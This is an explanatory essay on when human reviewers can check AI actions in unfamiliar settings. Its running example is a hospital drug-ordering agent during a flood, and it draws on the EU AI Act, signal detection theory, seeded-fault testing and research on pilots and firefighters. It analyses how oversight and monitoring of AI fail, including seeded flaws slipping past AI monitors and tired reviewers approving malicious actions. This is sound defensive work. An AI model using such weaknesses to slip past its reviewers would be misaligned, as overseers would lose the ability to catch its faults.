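# When human reviewers can serve as effective checks on AI actions in unfamiliar settings

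## What a human check on an AI is, and what makes a setting unfamiliar

Human oversight of AI means giving a person the task of watching what an AI system does and the power to correct it. Hospitals, welfare offices and carmakers rely on it, usually expecting the person to catch mistakes that testing missed. A reviewer, in this sense, is anyone who can approve, block, change or reverse the system's actions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a demanding standard, because a reviewer who is present, qualified and conscientious still falls short of it if the same harm would have happened without her. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*,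 Sterz and colleagues (2024) name four requirements for effective oversight, including the power to intervene and fitting intentions.

A hospital might use an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps without instructions for each one, to order its medicines. The agent reads stock levels, ward consumption, prices and delivery times, then drafts purchase orders. Its developers trained and tested it on several years of the hospital's ordinary business. A pharmacist approves each order before it goes out.

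Then the river floods. Planned operations stop, so the wards need less anaesthetic, but evacuated patients and infected wounds increase demand for insulin, antibiotics and tetanus vaccine. The main wholesaler's warehouse is flooded, but its ordering website runs from another city and still confirms every order. The agent sends the pharmacist an order for the usual products, in roughly the usual quantities, from the usual supplier. This order is a fault, meaning an action that somebody should block or correct. It is a silent fault because it comes with no visible sign, such as a failed test or an error message.

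### Approval, monitoring and audit

The pharmacist in this example reviews each order before it takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls this stage the critical window for intervention in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight of automated decisions. Approval in advance can prevent all of the harm, since nothing has happened yet. But every order has to wait for the pharmacist, including the sound ones, and in a flood, delaying a sound order for insulin until morning can also cause harm.

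The hospital could instead let the agent order freely and have the pharmacist watch a live log. By the time she sees that the week's insulin order is going to the flooded wholesaler, three orders have gone out. She can stop the fourth and try to cancel the others. Monitoring can stop the rest of a harmful sequence and reverse any earlier steps that can still be undone, so its value depends on how fast the agent works compared with how fast a person reads. Gaube and colleagues classify both kinds of intervention as real-time oversight, but when the pharmacist steps away, orders wait under the approval rule and continue to go out under monitoring.

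An audit reviews decisions after the fact. When there are too many decisions for anyone to read them all, reviewers may examine a sample. EDPS warns that the harm may already have occurred by then, and that errors outside the sample may never come to light. Gaube and colleagues call the corresponding layer systemic oversight, in which developers or managers look at aggregate results and then recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. This works well for recurring faults because it can prevent the next occurrence. If an audit finds that the agent orders too few antibiotics every January, the system can be corrected before the following January. An audit helps much less with a flood, which may be over before the audit begins.

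Unlike the other forms of review, audits can also cover the reviewers. According to EDPS, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the algorithm's recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure alone does not show whether the officers agreed with the algorithm or merely complied with it.

### Distribution shift and the four cases

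An AI system learns from past cases, and its test results hold for cases like those. Distribution shift is a difference between the data that an AI was trained on and the data that it meets in use. Let *x* stand for what the agent observes (stock, consumption, delivery times) and *y* for the order that would be right. Under distribution shift, the pairs in training and the pairs in use come from different probability distributions P(*x*, *y*). Because P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*), either factor can change. The observations, P(*x*), may change, as when the flood produces consumption figures that the agent has never seen. The right response to a given observation, P(*y* | *x*), may also change, as when a confirmation from the wholesaler used to mean a delivery within two days but no longer indicates anything about delivery.

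Software can look for a change in the observations because it shows up in the data. The right response may change without any sign in the data, since each input still looks ordinary on its own, as the order on the pharmacist's screen does.

Shift can also be gradual, as in model drift, where performance degrades over time. Gaube and colleagues list drift among the risks that oversight should address. Common things such as trucks and bright skies can also create unfamiliar conditions. EDPS cites the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky, and attributes it to lighting and obstacles that were too rare in the training data.

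The pharmacist's experience differs from the agent's training data, so a setting can be new to the AI, to the reviewer, to both or to neither.

| Setting | The pharmacist's situation | What her approval can add |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar to both | An ordinary winter week, with orders like hundreds before | She catches slips, but there are few to catch |
| New to the AI only | The flood comes, and she worked through the last one at this hospital | She knows which suppliers flood and which medicines run out |
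| New to the reviewer only | The agent learned from hospitals that flood often, and she has just moved from a dry region | She may block sound orders because they look strange |
| New to both | The flood is the first on record, and neither has met anything like it | She has general knowledge of medicines and logistics, and no experience to test it against |

The usual argument for human review assumes that the setting is new only to the AI. On this view, the AI has learned the patterns in its data, while a person knows something about how warehouses, roads and patients work, so the person's advantage grows as the setting becomes less like that data. EDPS itself accepts a version of this argument, saying that human judgement becomes essential when a self-driving car meets missing or damaged road markings, provided that the person has time to react and an interface that helps. Gaube and colleagues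 likewise consider handover, in which people take over when the AI reaches the limit of its competence, the least demanding way for oversight to succeed.

Human review can fail even when the reviewers know the setting. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, gave unsafe or incorrect advice in a number of cases. EDPS found the errors especially worrying for rare cancers and atypical patients, on whom IBM had not trained the system adequately. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch such errors. The setting was familiar to the oncologists, at least in principle, but many of them lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. EDPS doesn't report how many errors they caught or missed, so the case shows that the assumption can fail, but not how often.

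The rows of the table also overlap. A large language model may have been trained on a good deal of text about floods but none about this hospital's suppliers. The pharmacist may know the medicines thoroughly but very little about the wholesale trade. No one tells her which row she is in, either. On the morning of the flood, she sees the usual order on her screen and may well believe it is an ordinary week.

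Automation can also move her from one row to another. In a 1983 paper that EDPS quotes at length, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks its designers could not automate. A pharmacist who has spent five years approving an agent's orders has placed few herself. If she joined after the last flood, or has forgotten how the hospital coped with it, the setting is new to both her and the AI, even though managers believe it is new only to the AI. EDPS gives an example from aviation in which the automation involved no machine learning. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, relied on automated systems that they did not adequately understand, and were poorly equipped to fly by hand when those systems failed.

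### What the law expects of a reviewer

The EU's AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, makes human oversight compulsory for systems that it classes as high-risk. The wording on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, current as of 27 July 2026, obliges providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to:

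- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much, which experiments have found even in experienced radiologists;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
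- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, the article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There is an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the rule is considered disproportionate under the law.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, postponed them (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Under the text from the Council of the EU (2026), Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their area of use, such as employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to those that belong to regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already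 on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Article 14 might not apply to the hospital's agent, because the agent might not count as high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the two ways a system can fall into that class. Either it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs a third-party assessment, or it serves a listed purpose in one of eight sensitive areas. The European Commission's page *Essential Services* includes as examples systems that rank patients in emergency departments and systems that classify emergency calls. Software that restocks a pharmacy resembles neither, though a wrong order could hurt as many patients.

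Where Article 14 applies, it requires that people be *able* to do these things, but it doesn't specify what share of faults they should catch. EDPS doesn't offer its own legal interpretation, but it lists twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, several of which directly concern these abilities.

The first assumption is that automated systems will operate within specific and predetermined conditions. A provider can explain only the limitations it knows about. The agent's manual may cover price spikes and product recalls but not a flooded warehouse with a working website. EDPS therefore thinks that knowing a system's limits is not enough, and wants safeguards that keep the system from operating beyond its intended function. The next assumption is that a system will hand control to a person when a case is atypical. But a system may register high uncertainty and still carry on if its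 designers gave it no way to defer to a person.

Explanation tools are meant to help reviewers interpret a model correctly, but according to the EDPS, they mostly clarify routine decisions and may not expose the model's weaknesses in outlying cases, where a reviewer most needs to see them. Reviewers can also face obstacles to overriding a system. Between 2014 and 2019, advisers at Poland's public employment services had the power to override a profiling algorithm they supervised, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

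Awareness of automation bias may be the least protective of the five abilities. A pharmacist with sixty orders in her queue can understand automation bias and still approve each order at a glance. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) conclude in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

### Whether adding a person lowers the harm

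The practical question is under what conditions adding a human reviewer reduces harm compared with the same AI system working alone. The reviewer's presence and legal powers don't settle this. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, compares two imaginary hospitals, one where an AI tool writes the treatment plans alone and one where doctors review them. In its example, the tool is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%, so it is not obvious that the second hospital is safer.

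Some invented counts make the difficulty concrete. Of 100 plans, 10 are faulty. A doctor who corrects 6 of those, and who also spoils 9 of the 90 sound ones, has caught more than half of the faults and leaves 13 faulty plans where there were 10. Now let a flood raise the tool's faults to 40 in 100. A doctor who works exactly as well as before corrects 24, spoils 6 and leaves 22 faulty plans in place of 40, a large gain. But if the flood confuses the doctor as well, so that he corrects 12 and spoils 20, the patients end up with 48. When a setting is new to the AI, there is more for a reviewer to correct. When it is new to the reviewer too, that gain can shrink or turn into a loss. (The counts treat all faults as equally harmful, which they are not: a missing insulin delivery outweighs a surplus of bandages.)

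Published evidence gives some support to the pessimistic numbers. In-Mind reports promising examples of oversight that mitigated risks, but also that human involvement overall tends to reduce the accuracy of AI-based decisions, and it calls the AI Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve". Much of that evidence comes from tasks that the AI already performed better than humans, an advantage that is expected in familiar settings but can't be assumed in a flood.

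Adding a reviewer can also increase harm even if the reviewer changes no decisions. In-Mind reports that people are more willing to accept an AI system when a human is involved, and EDPS warns that organisations may neglect thorough testing because they expect the reviewer to catch any remaining errors. If the hospital would never have let the agent order medicines without a pharmacist's signature, the reviewed agent should be compared with the pharmacist placing the orders herself.

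## How to measure whether a review works

Comparing an AI system with and without its reviewer requires data on what the reviewer catches and what she wrongly blocks. Collecting this data is laborious, so it makes sense to check first whether she could catch anything.

### The four requirements

According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a person can reliably reduce a risk only if she meets four requirements:

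- causal power: her actions can make a real difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know what would reduce it;
- self-control: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests.

The requirements are easiest to tell apart in a pharmacist who lacks only one of them on the first day of the flood.

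Suppose she knows that the warehouse is under water, is wide awake and wants to stop the order, but the agent transmits its orders at midnight and her queue opens at eight. Her reject button only changes an entry in a database. The paper calls this a pseudo-option and gives the example of a stop button that doesn't work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on running AI programs that write code, warns that an approval step may record a click that could not have changed the action. It recommends an audit, which the author's own approval queue failed. The audit follows one proposed action from approval to its lasting effects, to check whether a rejection blocks every path and whether an action modified after approval needs new approval.

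A pharmacist with a working button may not know that she should press it. Gaube and colleagues split the problem into three parts: the relevant information has to be available, the reviewer has to notice it, and she has to interpret it correctly. News of the flooded warehouse may be in the purchasing department's inbox, where the pharmacist can't see it. Her screen may show it only as a nine-day change to a delivery date, in small grey type that she overlooks. Or she may read "confirmed" without realizing that its meaning has changed since last week. Each problem needs its own remedy, and more training won't help if the information never reaches her.

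Self-control fails when a person is exhausted or when the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. In the twentieth hour of her shift, the pharmacist may see the slipped date, understand it, intend to ring the wholesaler, and then approve the order out of habit.

The pharmacist who lacks only fitting intentions sees the fault, is fully alert and could intervene, but she approves the output anyway because her manager judges her by the length of her queue. Accountability can also backfire. According to the paper, reviewers who must file a report after every override may leave an output alone if they doubt they could justify changing it.

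The first three requirements together are also the paper's test of moral responsibility. By that test, a hospital that disciplines the pharmacist whose button was useless blames someone who was not responsible for the outcome.

The requirements help identify reviews that cannot work, but they are less useful for showing that a review does work. Each requirement is a matter of degree, and the paper doesn't specify how much is enough. "Sufficient" knowledge also comes close to meaning whatever knowledge turned out to be enough. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that the framework does not provide an empirically validated universal test.

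Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, see a similar weakness in checklists for the AI Act. An auditor can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff know about automation bias without learning whether anyone catches errors. The alternative is to have reviewers oversee a system for a set period and to record which errors they detect and whether their overrides are correct. This is expensive, and the results may not transfer to another context. A hospital can't use an existing figure instead because, according to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, there is no general assessment of how reliable human overseers are.

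### Sensitivity and threshold

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) argues that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and proposes using signal detection theory to study it. Psychologists use this theory to describe decisions based on uncertain evidence, such as judging whether a faint sound was present.

The theory assumes that every order arouses some suspicion in the pharmacist. Faulty orders arouse more on average, but some sound orders look odd and some faulty ones look fine. She blocks an order when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between her average suspicion for faulty orders and for sound ones, in standard deviations. Her response threshold, c, is how far above the midpoint between those averages her suspicion must rise before she blocks. At zero she favors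 neither blocking nor approving, while a positive value means that she needs stronger evidence of a fault and so approves more orders.

Nobody can observe her suspicion directly, but her decisions reveal both quantities. Let H be her hit rate, the share of faults that she catches, and F her false-alarm rate, the share of sound orders that she wrongly blocks. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

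The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for faulty and sound orders.

Take 10,000 orders of which 1% are harmful, and two pharmacists, one calm and one hurried. All the figures are invented.

| | Calm reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
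|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (H) | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate (F) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Faults caught, out of 100 | 80 | 50 |
| Sound orders wrongly blocked, out of 9,900 | 495 | 198 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.49 | 2.05 |
| Response threshold (c) | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Share of blocks that are justified | 14% | 20% |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 95% | 98% |

The hurried reviewer lets through 50 harmful orders, compared with 20 for the calm reviewer. But a manager who saw only the last two rows would prefer the hurried reviewer, because she makes fewer mistakes overall and her blocks are more often right. Her blocks are more often right because she blocks only the orders that look worst. Overall accuracy is an even poorer guide when faults are rare. If 1% of orders were faulty, a pharmacist who approved everything would be right 99% of the time.

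Sensitivity and threshold together also show why the hurried pharmacist misses 30 more faults than the calm one. A reviewer with the calm pharmacist's sensitivity and the hurried one's threshold would catch about 59 faults, so about 21 of the extra misses come from the hurried pharmacist's higher threshold and about 9 from her lower sensitivity. Instructions and incentives can change a reviewer's threshold, but sensitivity depends more on what she can see and how long she has to look.

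*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which uses language models as the overseers, applies the same distinction to the record of steps an AI shows for its work. An elaborate record might make errors harder to see, which would lower d′. It might also make the overseer more suspicious of everything, which would lower c. Either effect can change accuracy, so an accuracy score alone can't show which has happened. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly warns that when people work with AI advice, neither their accuracy nor their agreement with the AI shows whether the system's design has shifted their threshold.

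Both measures work only if someone can say which orders were faults. That is easy for an order sent to a flooded warehouse, but harder for one that leaves a ward short of insulin so that another has enough. Langer and colleagues also count unfair outputs as errors, but point out that measuring how well people detect them requires first choosing a standard of fairness.

### When a review pays

A review can catch faults and still cost more than it saves. Let p be the share of orders that are faulty, L the loss averted by catching a fault, B the cost of wrongly blocking a sound order, and R the cost of reviewing one order. On average, review is worth having when:

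p·H·L > (1 − p)·F·B + R

The left side is the expected gain per order, and the right side is the expected cost of false alarms plus the cost of the review.

Suppose a wrong block costs €20 and the calm pharmacist's review costs €5. With the rates above, her review costs €5.99 per order including wrong blocks, so it pays if a caught fault averts a loss of more than about €750. The hurried review costs €1 in working time and €1.40 in all, so it pays from about €280. But the inequality only compares each review with no review. If a caught fault averts a €2,000 loss, the calm review gains about €10 net per order and the hurried one less than €9. Below roughly €1,530, the hurried review does better than the calm one.

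An unfamiliar setting can change every term:

- The fault rate, p, rises when the setting is new to the AI, but not when it is new only to the reviewer.
- The hit rate, H, may rise if she knows floods well, and probably falls if she doesn't.
- The false-alarm rate, F, tends to rise when the setting is new to her.
- The loss averted, L, grows with the harm at stake, but only if blocking the order leads to something better. If no other wholesaler can deliver, a correct block averts very little.
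- The cost of a wrong block, B, can rise sharply. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* notes that in dispensing pills, false alarms may cause minor disruptions while misses could lead to dispensing errors, which favours a system that flags readily. In a flood, wrongly holding up the last available insulin is no minor disruption.
- The cost of review, R, rises because she has to ring suppliers and look up things that she used to know.

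R also depends on how many orders she reviews. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second reviewer is tired and used to approving, and may approve a malicious action. Each extra review can therefore lower H for the others. A hospital that applies the inequality to one order at a time will miss this effect.

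Review is at its worst when H falls below F. In the flood, the faulty order is for the usual products from the usual wholesaler, while a sound order might be for four times the usual antibiotics from a company the pharmacist has never heard of. If she blocks whatever looks strange, she will block sound orders more often than faulty ones, and her d′ will be negative.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of orders are faulty, a caught fault averts €5,000, a wrong block costs €500 and a review costs €20. A pharmacist who knows floods, catches 80% of faults (H = 0.80) and blocks 10% of sound orders (F = 0.10) saves an expected €800 per order at a cost of €60. A pharmacist who catches 20% of faults and blocks 50% of sound orders saves €200 at a cost of €220, so the review loses an expected €20 per order even though one order in five is faulty.

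The same quantities determine how readily she should block. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that the best threshold follows from the probability of a fault, the reviewer's sensitivity and the ratio of costs to benefits. In the present notation, for a positive d′:

best c = ln[(1 − p)·B / (p·L)] / d′

With a fault rate of 1%, a B of €20 and an L of €2,000, the best threshold for the calm pharmacist is almost exactly zero, so her actual threshold of 0.40 is somewhat too lenient. If the fault rate rises to 20% with the same costs, the best threshold drops to about −1.3, and she should block on much weaker evidence. With the flood's higher costs (€500 and €5,000) at the same fault rate, it is about −0.4. A reviewer who doesn't know that the fault rate has risen has no reason to change her threshold, so her hit rate will stay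 the same and she will let through twenty times as many faults.

### Two reviewers who miss the same faults

Adding a second reviewer is an obvious remedy, and the AI Act usually requires one for remote biometric identification. The second reviewer adds less if she tends to miss the same cases as the first.

Suppose that each of two pharmacists misses 20% of faults, and that either can block an order. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of cases. If their misses correlate, the joint miss rate is higher. For two reviewers with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses, it is:

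m² + ρ·m·(1 − m)

With m at 0.20 and ρ at 0.5, 0.04 + 0.08 = 12% of faults get past both pharmacists, three times the rate for independent reviewers. The second pharmacist still catches 80% of all faults, but she is there to catch the ones the first has missed, and she catches only 40% of those.

The two pharmacists' errors can be correlated even if they never speak to each other. Suppose that two thirds of faults are easy and both pharmacists always catch them, while each misses 60% of the hard ones. Each then misses 20% of faults overall. Both miss 36% of the hard faults, which is 12% of all faults, the same as the figure above. Their errors are correlated only because the same faults are hard for both. They may have had the same training, or be looking at the same screen with the same worthless confirmation from the wholesaler.

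An unfamiliar setting can make hard faults more common. If every fault during the flood is hard, each pharmacist misses 60% of them and the pair together miss 36%. A test in an ordinary week would have led the hospital to expect the pair to miss 12%.

The second reviewer also adds false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 5% of sound orders and their errors are independent, together they block almost 10%. Her presence may also make the first reviewer less careful. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring case with two designated overseers, they found a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves the work to the other.

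A second reviewer therefore helps most if she has information that the first lacks. Someone who calls the wholesaler may add more than another pharmacist reading the same order. A machine reviewer might also miss different faults than a person would, but this has to be measured.

### Testing with seeded faults

Most organisations record approvals, but these records are almost no help in estimating H or F. The calm pharmacist approves about 94% of orders. A colleague who blocked the same number at random would have the same approval rate but would catch only about 6 of the 100 faults. Her signature is no better as evidence, because it looks the same whether or not she read the order. In-Mind notes of its imaginary hospital that a doctor's approval alone doesn't make a diagnosis more accurate.

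Measuring the hit rate requires knowing which orders are faulty, so the hospital can plant some faulty ones. It takes real orders, alters them (a dose ten times too strong, a supplier that has closed) and mixes them into the pharmacist's queue without telling her which they are. A separate safeguard keeps any planted order she approves from reaching a wholesaler. The share of planted orders she blocks is an estimate of H. To estimate F, a colleague with more time checks which of the unaltered orders she blocked were sound.

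A test of reviewers needs both planted faults and sound cases, because a pharmacist who blocked every order would score 100% on the planted faults. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes testing only one kind of case as a surprisingly common mistake. The formulas don't work with perfect scores, because z has no finite value at 0 or 1. The usual correction treats 25 catches out of 25 as 24.5 out of 25, or 0.98.

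In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of test for people who approve the actions of AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a broader version for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. It measures the share of seeded flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers, because people see very little of what the agents do. In one of the paper's estimates, agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and people review 0.00005% to 0.0001% of them, or around fifty. If only a tenth of all flaws reach a reviewer who catches 80% of the flaws she sees, she catches 8% of the total.

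Such a test is hard to run well, partly because a small number of planted faults gives an imprecise estimate. If the pharmacist catches 20 of 25 planted faults, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 91%. If she catches 200 of 250, the range narrows to about 75% to 84%. But planting 250 faults among 10,000 orders would more than triple the fault rate she encounters. She may come to expect faults and flag orders more readily, and the test would then overstate her performance in normal work. Spreading the faults over a longer period reduces this problem but delays the result, and by then the agent may have been updated several times.

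A more serious objection is that planted faults may not show how well reviewers catch failures in unfamiliar settings. Someone has to think of each fault first, so the faults tend to resemble failures that people already know about. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that such a test covers only known types of failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) explains that this gap is hard to close because developers build agents to work flexibly across many contexts, so nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures in advance. For example, before the first flood on record, nobody at the hospital would have thought to plant an order that was faulty because it was normal.

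A good result applies only to the kinds of fault that were tested. A pharmacist who catches 95% of wrong doses may not catch other errors as reliably. A bad result is more informative, because a reviewer who misses familiar faults in calm conditions is unlikely to do better with unfamiliar ones in a crisis.

Leaving some types of fault out of the reviewers' training can make the test somewhat more relevant to new failures. If reviewers catch 90% of the types they have practised on and 40% of the others, the 40% is the better guide to how they would handle something new. People from outside the hospital could write the faults left out of training, perhaps using incidents from hospitals that have been through a flood. Even so, these faults would be new only to the reviewers, because someone else would already have imagined or experienced them.

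Tracking real faults can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track defects in the work AI systems produce for their research and development, recording how severe each defect was, how long it took to find and whether a person had reviewed the work. A hospital could similarly track orders that turned out to be wrong after a pharmacist had approved them. But faults enter such a log only after the review has failed, and silent faults may never enter it. For example, if a patient's insulin runs out during a flood, staff may blame the flood and never look at the order.

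## How well people decide in situations they have not met before

The hospital can't use planted faults to test how reviewers would handle a flood that nobody foresaw, so it has to rely on psychological research into how well experienced people decide in unfamiliar conditions. Most of this research is about people who take action themselves, such as firefighters and pilots, so it applies only indirectly to reviewers.

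### How experts decide by recognition

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how the commanders of firefighting crews make decisions when they have no time to compare options. The researchers expected each commander to weigh two options at most. In fact the commanders usually came up with one, and it was usually all they needed. Klein's explanation, the recognition-primed decision model, appears in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which he wrote with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgement. The model has four steps:

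1. Cues at the scene remind the commander of a kind of fire that she has met or imagined before.
2. Her memory supplies one plausible course of action.
3. She imagines carrying it out in this particular building and looks for the point where it would go wrong.
4. If she finds no problem, she goes ahead. If she finds one, she modifies the plan, and if she can't easily do that, she turns to the next most plausible plan and imagines that one.

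The first two steps are quick and mostly unconscious, while the third takes deliberate effort. All three rely on patterns learned over years. The commanders had more than a decade of experience, and researchers have estimated that a chess master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns.

Experts often can't say which cues they use. Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers identified the cues by going through specific incidents with the nurses, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse with long experience of adult patients would presumably have misread them.

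On the morning of the flood, the pharmacist's screen shows an order for the usual products and quantities from the usual supplier. She recognises it as routine restocking, so approving it is the obvious response. She will approve it on recognition alone if she skips the third step, in which she might picture a lorry leaving the wholesaler's yard and remember that the yard is under water.

### When a quick judgement deserves trust

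Kahneman had studied the failures of expert intuition and Klein its successes. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must have stable relationships between the cues a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have had the chance to learn those relationships through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under conditions that can be specified.

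Long-term political events lack the regularity that people would need to learn to predict them. Kahneman and Klein cite a study by Philip Tetlock in which highly educated specialists predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. During a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding, by contrast, heat weakens steel in a regular way, but the firefighters have had no opportunity to learn how such a building behaves.

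During the flood, a wholesaler's confirmation no longer predicts a delivery, and the pharmacist has never practised on orders placed in a flood. The lack of practice is easier to fix, because the hospital can call in someone who has worked through a flood elsewhere. That person's experience helps less if conditions change so fast that nothing on the screen predicts delivery for more than a few hours.

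Reviewing orders may be a poor way to acquire skill even in ordinary weeks. A blocked order never arrives, so the pharmacist seldom learns whether it was sound. If she approves a faulty one, the consequences may appear weeks later on a ward where nobody connects them with her. Kahneman and Klein call environments with misleading feedback "wicked", a term from the psychologist Robin Hogarth. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which infected the patients and made his predictions come true. A pharmacist who blocks every order from a supplier she doesn't know could similarly persuade herself that she has prevented dozens of bad deliveries.

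She also cannot use her own confidence as a guide. People cannot reliably tell whether an intuition comes from skill or from a crude shortcut, and they tend to feel surer when their evidence is consistent, even if it is weak and redundant. The product, quantity, supplier and confirmation on her screen are consistent because they all reflect the same ordinary past.

Expertise also tends to be patchier than it looks to outsiders. Auditors who are good with accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. The pharmacist may be an expert on doses and a beginner on warehouses, although her approval covers both. Klein points out that real experts can often recognise when a case fits no familiar category, as some physicians do before deliberately searching for a diagnosis, but this ability depends on something looking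 wrong.

### What slower reasoning can still do

People who can't rely on familiar patterns can still reason from causes. The flood has changed what a confirmation means, but water still blocks roads and insulin still spoils in the heat. Even if the pharmacist has never dealt with a flood, she can work out that insulin will reach the ward only if the wholesaler has stock, someone can load it, a road is open, and the refrigeration works all the way. She can check most of this by telephone.

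This kind of reasoning is slow and competes with other demanding work for her attention. It is also limited by how well she understands the causes. If she doesn't know that the hospital's second supplier buys its insulin from the flooded wholesaler, she may reason carefully and still switch to a supplier that can't deliver. She also has to decide to start reasoning this way, which she is unlikely to do while the order looks routine.

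A premortem, which Klein developed for project teams, prompts people to look for problems before a plan begins. The members imagine that their plan has ended in disaster, and each spends two minutes writing down the reasons. Before deploying the agent, the hospital could ask staff to imagine that the wards have run out of insulin even though a pharmacist approved every order, and to explain how it happened. The rationale is that people think of more criticisms when they are told that an outcome is certain. That does not show that a premortem raises a reviewer's hit rate. It may be more useful for deciding which faults to plant.

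### Pilots who meet a known emergency in an unexpected form

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies regularly, so they offer a good test of how far practice carries over to new conditions. In an experiment published in 2013, Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes the experiment for general readers. The pilots faced three events, each in both the form familiar from training and an unexpected form: an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift; a sudden change of wind near the ground; and an engine failure on take-off. They responded to the familiar versions appropriately and much alike. Their responses to the unexpected versions were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots.

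The pilots evidently knew the correct responses, because they had just given them or were about to. The standard exercise gives pilots little practice at recognizing a problem, since a pilot who knows that a stall is coming doesn't have to identify it. Casner and his colleagues concluded that such training may produce rote skills tied to the training situation.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) studied surprise more narrowly by having 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they anticipated it and once when it surprised them. The pilots had more difficulty following the recovery procedure when surprised. Since the same people flew in both conditions, differences in skill between pilots can't explain the result. One pilot said he had held a different "mental image" of the task ahead and had to change his frame of mind quickly. Annemarie Landman, the lead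 researcher, told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only in predictable, scripted scenarios are "brittle" and may fail in an emergency. Surprise also delays responses, and Boeing allowed too little time for this in its assumptions about how fast 737 MAX pilots would respond to a malfunction.

Landman and the same colleagues, joined by Peter van Oorschot, compared two kinds of training in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), which neither of the other two experiments did. The study used two groups of ten pilots and an aircraft model largely unfamiliar to them. Both groups practised responding to problems that made the aircraft hard to control. According to Inside Science, the researchers told one group which problems to expect and left the other to work them out as they occurred. The second group's scenarios also varied more.

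In a later surprise test, the pilots with unpredictable training used throttle and airspeed more effectively, according to PsyPost (2018). Both matter in such an emergency because the force from an aircraft's control surfaces depends on its airspeed. These pilots had learned a principle they could apply to an event they hadn't rehearsed, which is a narrower gain than a general ability to cope with surprises.

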